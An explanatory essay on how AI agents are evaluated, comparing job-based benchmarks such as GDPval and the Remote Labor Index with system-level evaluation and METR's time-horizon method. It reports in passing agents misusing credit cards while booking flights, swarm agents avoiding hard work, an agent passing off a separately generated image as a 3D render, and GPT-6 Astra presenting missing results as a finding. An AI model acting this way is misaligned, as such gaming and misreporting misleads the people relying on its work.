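# Evaluating AI agents as substitutes for human roles or as new kinds of systems

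## Two ways to judge an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or email. In most tests of agents, the testers give the agent a piece of work that someone does for pay and compare the result with a person's output or working time. Critics object that an agent is very different from a human worker. A company can run a thousand copies of it at once, working too fast for anyone to monitor, and every copy may have the same fault. The critics would rather test the whole arrangement of agents, people, tools and rules, since that is what a company uses.

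Software engineering has evidence of both kinds. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a widely used coding test of the same name, which contains 500 real problems from the issue lists of 12 open-source projects. The agent reads the report and edits the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the fix works. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much passing these tests shows about the quality of a fix. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 agent-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, so their judgement was noisy. Even after METR allowed for the noise, they would have rejected about half of the agent fixes that had passed the automated tests. Some were badly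 written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

METR's sample included OpenAI's GPT-5. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, to run many agents at once to build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how the first arrangement failed. All the agents had equal standing and recorded their work in one shared file, which only one agent at a time could lock and edit. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents produced only as much as one to three would have. They also avoided the hard parts of the job. Cursor then had planner agents divide up the work and each worker agent do one piece in its own copy of the code. That version ran for a week without human help and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. The browser more or less worked,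 though Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

The coding test had shown that one agent, working alone on a written problem, can often produce a fix that passes the project's tests. This is useful to know, since the swarm could not have made progress without workers that had this skill. But passing the tests does not show that a maintainer would accept the fix. Scores from single runs also could not have predicted the trouble with the lock, because an agent working alone has no other agent to wait for.

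### Terms

Cursor changed the result largely by changing the harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop of observing its surroundings, acting, and observing again. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to decide which tests count as agent tests. A later experiment shows how much the harness matters. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), Cursor's old and new swarms rebuilt the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time budget. Using the model Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80% of a held-back set of tests in four hours. The old one went so far off track that Cursor had to pause it before its second hour.

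A human baseline is the measured performance or completion time of people on the same task. METR's 68% is one, but METR warns against treating it as a fair comparison, because the agents had a single attempt and human developers usually revise their work after feedback. A baseline can also mislead because of how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and the AI's.

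A task-replacement evaluation, such as SWE-bench Verified, scores an agent on work taken from human jobs, against human output or human time. A system-level evaluation assesses a whole arrangement of agents, people, tools and rules. The case for system-level evaluation is compatible with keeping task-replacement tests, but their pass rates don't show how an agent solved a task. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) credits these tests with moving the field towards real, many-step work, then points out that two agents may both solve a task while differing greatly in retries, failed edits, computing used and how often a person had to step in.

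Some tests fall between these two approaches. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) varied both the model and the scaffold, testing nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They also searched the logs rather than relying on scores alone. But the unit of evaluation was still an agent performing a task.

### Where the human yardstick came from

People compared machines with humans before AI was a field. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a machine succeeds if its answers to questions pass for a human's. Gonçalves (2024) argues in *Passed the Turing Test* that language models now meet this standard with ordinary people, though not in the way Turing expected. Turing had imagined machines that people would raise and teach like children.

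In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested judging AI by an "employment test" instead of by conversation, which is a strange proxy for usefulness. Under the proposal, reproduced by the Foresight Institute, an AI program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson took sample jobs from an American listing, including paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, tour guide, and marriage and family counselor. To colleagues who might call this far too hard, Nilsson replied that humans do all of those things, so a "human-level" system must be able to do them too. Nilsson wanted a general system that could learn any of these jobs, as a person can, rather than a separate machine for each. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) took this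 up as a pragmatic goal after concluding that a fine-grained measure of general intelligence was practically impossible.

The best-known later version of the employment test is in the OpenAI Charter of 2018, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Nilsson's version, it requires a system to outperform people rather than just do acceptable work, and it measures economic value rather than the number of jobs. A system could therefore qualify while leaving a good deal of badly paid work undone. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI and more on questions of power.

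### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that imitating people is the wrong goal. A machine that does what a worker already does can replace that worker, who loses wages and bargaining power, while wealth and then political influence go to the machines' owners. A fully automated economy could in principle share its income widely, but the trap is that people whose work nobody needs would have no leverage if the owners later decided to stop sharing. People remain indispensable when machines instead help them do something new.

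Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is the less valuable path. If an ancient Greek inventor had automated every job of the day, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and cheap pots, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because most of the value since then came from goods and services that did not yet exist. He argues that people pursue imitation anyway because it suits those who make the decisions. Researchers can take a human ability as proof that a task is possible, and managers can swap a machine into one task and easily measure the change. American tax law also favours capital, with a top federal rate in 2021 of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

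Unlike the argument about bargaining power, the argument about difficulty depends on how good AI is. Brynjolfsson wrote that machines often find superhuman feats easier than ordinary human tasks, and cited earlier work that found no occupation out of 950 in which machine learning could do everything. That work predates today's agents, so it is weaker evidence now. The essay also doesn't apply directly to testing, since one can measure how close a machine is to doing an accountant's job without wanting it to take the job.

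Still, developers tend to build for the benchmarks that everyone reports. For that reason, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to tests in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). The paper accepts that the focus on beating people sped up progress but warns of its limits and dangers. *JobBench* (2026) tries to address the problem by choosing tasks that workers say they would like to hand over, though it still draws every task from a human occupation.

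The human comparison persists despite criticism because AI companies, economists and policymakers all have uses for it. AI companies use it to decide what to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* ties scores on coding tests to the company's deployment and safety decisions, and reports an audit that found about 30% of the tasks in one popular test to be broken. Economists want to know what work an employer would accept. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study that graded AI output on a nine-point scale, where a 7 meant work that a manager could use without edits. As of late 2025, models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, while their chance of a 9, "superior" work, never exceeded 50%. Policymakers need a reference point because a score of 60% on a biology test might be worse than a student's or better than any expert's. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model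 Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), offers what seems the right rule, which is that research on these models can, and presumably must, begin from human abilities, but should not require a model to do something the human way to count as able to do it.

### How an agent differs from an employee

Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, written for the OECD, warns against treating an AI program as "an unusual human being". The differences that matter most for testing are these:

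- A company can copy a working agent in minutes at almost no cost, whereas it has to find and train each new employee.
- Agents can work far faster than people can check: Cursor's newer swarm peaks at about 1,000 commits a second, a rate at which code review and team meetings cannot keep up.
- An hour of an agent's work has no standard wage, and in the SQLite experiment different mixes of models gave similar quality at enormously different costs.
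- Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a mistake that one copy makes is likely to turn up in many others.
- An agent can hold only a limited amount of text in view, and it loses the rest unless the harness stores or summarises it.
- An agent starts without the unwritten knowledge of a workplace, such as which rules matter and whom to ask.
- An agent has no salary, licence or reputation to lose, and no court can hold it liable, so other people bear the cost of its mistakes.

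Comparing an agent with a worker can still be useful. Lin advises users to treat the model like a brilliant new hire who knows engineering but not the company's code. He also says the planners and workers in Cursor's final design resemble some human software teams. Cursor had set out not to assume that human organisations were the right model, and arrived at that design by trial and error.

### Three questions

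Much of the disagreement over tests of AI agents comes from treating three separate questions as one: what agents can do, what work they will replace, and what harm they can cause.

In the METR study, about half of the passing fixes would not have got past a maintainer, which counts against replacing programmers with agents. METR does not call this a limit on capability, because better instructions and a round of feedback might well correct many of the faults. A test of what agents can do should give them all such help. Forecasting replacement requires testing them under ordinary workplace conditions, and even that will not be enough, because a job includes more than its most testable task. Brynjolfsson gives the example of radiologists, whose occupation has 26 listed tasks besides reading scans, such as comforting a worried patient.

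Institutions also change at their own pace. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* attributes premature forecasts of job loss to the assumption that machines take over a skill as soon as they surpass people at it. Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, expects AI to transform work before it replaces workers. OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising product fits that expectation. It was built with coding agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), but engineers still managed the agents and had to deal with problems including sloppy code and unsafe actions.

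An agent's potential for harm is also separate from how well it does a job, because it can do damage while completing a task and can be dangerous even if it is a poor worker. Kapoor and Stroebl searched agent logs and found that agents had misused credit cards while booking flights. A grader that checks only for the right booking would miss this. Davis adds that rare but catastrophic errors may never appear in a controlled test and then surface once the system is in wide use. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may matter a great deal for safety but have no bearing on whether laboratory technicians keep their jobs.

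## Benchmarks built from human jobs

Forecasting which work agents will replace requires, at a minimum, tests made of work that people now do for pay. Four recent benchmarks try to provide such tests. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations that account for a large share of American pay. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) contains 240 freelance projects. Agents' Last Exam, led by the University of California, Berkeley, has about 1,500 tasks from 55 fields, and the Epoch Automation Reports use the regular work of one research organisation. The makers follow roughly the same steps. They choose some kinds of work and have professionals supply tasks, usually with the finished product. They then give an agent the instructions and files, and judge its output against what a competent person would deliver.

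In papers published in the same month of 2025, GPT-5 beat human experts in 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the RLI. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks test different work and define success differently.

### Choosing the work

Benchmarks built from human jobs usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance and frequency. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) first picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. They had GPT-4o label every O*NET task as digital or not, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by their O*NET ratings, were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a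 total of about $3 trillion a year. GDPval therefore leaves out manual jobs, which Nilsson's employment test includes, and the other benchmarks are also limited to work that people can do on a computer.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of the freelance marketplace Upwork, because they found that O*NET, which describes long-term occupations, fits freelance work poorly. They dropped categories that needed physical labour, a long wait for results (search-engine optimisation, for example) or products that evaluators could not easily inspect in a browser. They then bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers, for $41 each on average. They kept 240 of the initial 550 projects, in 23 categories. Most of these were real commissions, so each project comes with a price and the hours that the professional reported. The projects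 average 28.9 hours and $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) also asked experts for past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Unlike GDPval and the RLI, this benchmark requires something definite to check each result against. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" would not qualify, but rebuilding an existing game in a named tool would, because a script can compare the maps and characters with the original. This requirement makes grading cheap and repeatable, but it excludes much of what a studio pays a game designer to do, which is to come up with the game. To stop developers from training on the answers, the team released only about a tenth of the tasks.

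### A GDPval task from request to score

Professionals with at least four years of experience in an occupation, and 14 on average, write the GDPval tasks for it. For each task, the writer describes a typical work request, attaches any reference files, and supplies a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. The writer also matches the request to O*NET tasks and estimates how long the work takes. Others in the occupation then review the task five times on average, correcting the time estimate if it looks wrong and sending the task back for changes. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released take a person an average of 404 minutes each, or nearly seven hours.

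The model gets the request and the files and produces its deliverable in one go, with no chance to ask what the client meant. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task. Three experts from the occupation then graded each output, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. Each expert sees the request, the files and the unlabeled deliverables, ranks the deliverables, and explains the ranking in writing. One comparison takes more than an hour.

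The expert graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a machine because, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, which is close to parity with one experienced professional's version of the work.

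A win rate counts every loss the same, whether the model produced a report with an ugly layout or a catastrophic answer. OpenAI therefore had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of the ratings, they preferred the model's version after all. They rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings and catastrophic in roughly 3%, a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

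Some of the losses had little to do with professional skill. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. A company using GPT-5 for such work would presumably soon make the same fix, so the original score understated what the model could do.

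### What counts as a pass

The RLI team tried detailed rubrics and found that they often failed to capture whether a project was complete. A design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Three evaluators therefore compare each agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The deliverable passes if a majority think it satisfies the brief at least as well as the human version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

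Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is hard to compare with the 71% for GDPval because nearly every deliverable failed at that point, and two people who reject almost everything will almost always agree, even if they differ about the few good ones. The evaluators needed only about 11 minutes per deliverable, probably because the faults were obvious. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The team expects agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

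Agents' Last Exam mostly uses scripts for grading. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the right software installed, and cannot see the folder that holds the expert's answer. The most common scoring rule first checks whether the deliverable meets a basic condition, such as a cutting path on which the machine tool doesn't collide with anything. If it does, it can earn points for accuracy; otherwise it scores zero. The benchmark reports an average score, which includes partial credit, and a pass rate, which counts only tasks with full marks.

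An AI judge would be cheaper than paying experts and would suit more kinds of work than a script. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for the RLI. The Center, which created the benchmark with Scale AI, tuned the judge on older agents until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

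One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The agent made a crude, malformed model and produced an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and operating such software is among the things agents do worst. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress. But its absolute scores are less reliable, and someone deciding whether to hire a freelancer would want those.

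### Scores in late 2026

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard at 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Its first published score was 16.1%, from a run that US export controls had interrupted after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if the model had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of any rival.

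Better models account for only part of this sixfold rise. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the newer runs, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It also gave agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and a computer with over 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. This is a fair test of what agents can do, and a business would use them in much the same way, but the chart alone doesn't show how fast the models improved.

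The RLI figure is probably also out of date. Many of the failures involve operating graphical software, and models have since improved at that. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks in desktop programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen even faster. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best result was 24.0%, by GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding harness, Codex. No agent fully passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, which the designers meant to last for years. By November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place at 45.9%. Kimi 3.1 Pro, from China, and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for second at 43.4%. The gap between first and second is three of this version's 122 tasks, too few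 to say much about which model is the better worker.

The two sets of results are also not strictly comparable, because the June paper used 152 public tasks. Developers can download and train on the public tasks, though the organisers plan to replace them about every six months. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Still, a near doubling in five months is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

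GDPval is harder to update because the expert panels are expensive. A separate ranking, GDPval-AA, uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates each model by how it fares against others. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 first among its 390 models in June, with a rating of 1,932. These ratings put models in order but do not give the share of tasks on which an expert would prefer the model's work, so they cannot replace the 47.6% figure, which describes models that are now more than a year old.

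The Epoch Automation Reports are the newest of the four. In *We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Best result at launch | Latest result | Source of the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons in which experts rate the model's work as good as a professional's or better | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Elo of 1,932 on GDPval-AA, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Doroshenko |
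| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a reasonable client would accept | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025) | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | Scale Labs |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with full marks | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex (June 2026) | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | Snorkel AI |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Average share of rubric items met | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | The same | Hong and colleagues |

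### Why the same model scores so differently

The length of the projects may not explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI, even though the RLI's freelance projects average 29 hours and GDPval's tasks average seven. Within GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a person under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long the human had taken, success stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music from a recording, but took only minutes on others that take people hours, such as digital art or coding. METR's practice of measuring agents by the length of task they can handle therefore works better for software than for a collection as mixed as the RLI.

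The kind of work probably explains more of the difference between GDPval and RLI results than the amount of work does. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the RLI has many animation, architecture and product design projects, where an agent has to look at its work, spot mistakes and fix them in specialised software. In the first RLI results, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. The agents did well on sound effects, logos, report writing and interactive charts, and would have scored much higher on a version of the RLI made only of such projects.

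The context supplied with each task also matters, though the two benchmarks differ less in this respect. In both, the person who did the job writes the instructions and so knows what to include. OpenAI tested how much this helps by cutting its prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details about where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. An employee would be expected to work it out, and could also ask a colleague. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they classified Claude Opus 4.7's failures. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, and relatively few from carrying it out badly.

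GDPval's grading rule is stricter than RLI's in one respect. A GDPval deliverable can be good enough to use and still lose to the expert's, as many of GPT-5's did. RLI evaluators also compare the work with a professional's, but they are told to think like a reasonable client, who may not care about small differences. GDPval's higher scores are therefore unlikely to come from lenient graders.

The pass threshold matters most when a benchmark reports partial credit. Suppose a deliverable has ten requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet 90% of them on average, but it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Real results show a similar gap between average score and pass rate. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon has an average score of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9%. On the easiest tier in June, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7%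 and passed 38.1%. At Epoch, the leading models met about two thirds of the requirements, but staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

These differences can change which model comes first. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many RLI projects as GPT-5.5, but on Agents' Last Exam in June, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 24.0% and Fable 5 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, scored 22.0%. Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice among good harnesses. The harness is still partly responsible for the reversal, since GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses. Even so, an employer choosing between these two models would do better to use the benchmark closest to the work in question than an average of all four.

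Strong results on coding tests carry over only partly to professional work in other fields. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but passed 23.3% of the tasks from Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt at the command line. Both sets have about a hundred tasks. Those from Agents' Last Exam are professional projects from many fields, and knowing how to use a computer does not seem to be the main obstacle in them.

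### The jobs that benchmarks miss

Even an agent with a perfect score on these benchmarks would have been tested on only part of the work people are employed to do. Wang and colleagues used a language model to match 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the occupations and skills in O*NET. They found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although they estimate that 88% of its tasks are digital. Legal work accounts for 0.3%, although an estimated 70% of it is digital. The matching is approximate because a model did it, but it agreed with human annotators about nine times in ten on a sample of 90.

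The mismatch is similar for skills. Benchmark designers favour two, getting information and working with computers, which together make up less than 6% of what the American workforce does when weighted by importance. Their benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because a test is much easier to write when the instructions fit in a paragraph and a program can check the answer. That seems right, and it means agents will probably improve fastest at the work that is easiest to grade, and scores will make them look more generally employable than they are.

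Benchmarks designed to span many professions cover more work domains. GDPval covers 47.8% of domains with only 220 tasks, the largest share in this analysis. TheAgentCompany, an influential benchmark from 2024, has 175 tasks and covers 30.4% of domains, but it covers nearly as many skills as GDPval. It also gives credit at checkpoints, which shows how far a failed run got. Much of the later work on realistic office tasks takes the same approach with harder material.

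Agents' Last Exam, which came out after this analysis, partly addresses the problem. It matches 16 earlier benchmarks to its own list of 55 fields and finds that 13 of the fields had no tasks at all. The new benchmark covers all 55, as expected since its designers drew up the list, but some fields have few tasks. Of the 122 tasks in the November version, business, computing and health have 19 each, while the social sciences have one and law has two, which is too few to show how well an agent would do in a law firm.

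Some of the omissions are deliberate. The RLI excludes tutoring because it requires talking to a client, and project management because it requires a team. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or conversation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not show that agents could take over a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

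### Testing agents on one organisation's work

Burnham then helped to build the Epoch Automation Reports, which address some of this criticism. They build on an attempt in February 2026 by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, to hand over his own job to AI, which failed every task he gave it. The reports extend this to regular work across the organisation, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Agents have to gather context and use tools as a member of staff would, and Epoch judges their work by the standards it applies to its employees. This comes closer to testing a whole job than a collection of requests from strangers does, though an agent still receives one assignment at a time. Epoch is also a small research group with a technical staff, so the results may not apply to other workplaces, such as a hospital office.

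The most interesting failures are ones that a checklist of required outputs would have missed. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The work would still have passed a check for a completed experiment, a table of results and a written conclusion. To catch the mistake, someone has to ask whether the result makes sense, and in most organisations a colleague or manager does this.

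Fable 5.1 made a different sort of mistake when it was asked to design a new graphic in the style of Epoch's charts. It had many examples to learn from, but its graphic was so crowded that the point was hard to find. A human designer given the same assignment drew something clean and simple. Hong and colleagues say that the models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. They also warn that 65% does not mean 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. For instance, suggesting a promising research direction is easier than turning it into an experiment that someone could run.

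### Putting a price on the results

Despite their gaps, these benchmarks connect a score to work with a known price, which an exam or a puzzle cannot do. One can therefore estimate whether using an agent would be profitable.

Patwardhan and colleagues work this out for a simple policy: let the model try once, have an expert review the result, and have the expert do the job from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Let *H* be the time a person needs for the job, *M* the time the model needs, *R* the time for the review and *w* the model's win rate. The expected time is then

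*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

On the released tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do the work (*H*) and 109 minutes to review the model's output (*R*). GPT-5 takes less than five minutes, so it is about 90 times as fast as the expert if quality is ignored. But its win rate is 39%, and when the expert reviews each output and redoes the unsatisfactory ones, the whole process takes about 360 minutes on average. This is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, and it reduces the cost by a factor of 1.18.

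By the same formula, trying the model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*, which puts the break-even win rate at about 28% for a model as quick as GPT-5. The older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. Most of the time spent using a model goes to review, so a better way of checking work could save more time than a faster model. The estimate is rough because it leaves out catastrophic mistakes that get past review, and in some professions one of these would wipe out the savings from hundreds of tasks. It also assumes that human work needs no review, which biases it against the model.

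Manus passed 2.5% of the RLI projects at launch, but these were cheaper on average and made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Mazeika and colleagues also track the cost of buying all the projects if a client used an agent wherever one does acceptable work for less than the freelancer. This measure works like a consumer price index for freelance labour and should fall as agents improve.

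The reports in Epoch's test originally included making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the test and has partly automated that step in its daily work. The 65% therefore covers only the remaining tasks, and it could stay the same for years even as staff hand more tasks to AI.

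## Measuring agents in hours of human work

A benchmark score such as Epoch's 65% depends on which tasks are in the test, so scores from different tests are hard to compare. Every model from 2019 would also have scored zero on a test hard enough to separate today's models. METR avoids these problems by expressing ability in hours of human work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

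METR's graph of time horizons is one of the best-known charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People often post the graph as evidence that models will soon replace many knowledge workers. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what an hour on METR's scale measures.

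### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A program scores every task.

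METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow worker than the ordinary average does.

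METR leaves failed attempts out of this calculation. On the two sets with the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but some presumably failed because the task was too hard to finish in the time they had. If METR treated an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, its estimates of task length would rise, and so would the agents' horizons. For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no successful human time and used researchers' estimates.

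METR then runs the agent on each task six times (eight in the 2025 paper). Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

- P(success) is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task.
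- *t* is the task's length in human working time.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to 16. Fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 50%.

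Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. Four hours is two halvings below 16, so σ(2β) must equal 0.8, which makes 2β about 1.39 and β about 0.69. A 64-hour task is two doublings above the 50% horizon, so the agent's chance of completing it is σ(−1.39), or about 20%. With this slope, the formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*). The agent would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks, but its success rate would reach 99% only on tasks of less than ten minutes.

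Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could complete 99% of them, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

An agent may consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks it reliably completes could get much more reliable work out of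 it than the 50% figure suggests.

### From two seconds to a working week

Horizons in the 2025 paper ranged from two seconds for the oldest model, GPT-2 from 2019, to about 110 minutes for the best, OpenAI's o3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2029.

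In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR fixed or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. It then measured 14 of the models again.

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks, in minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
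| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

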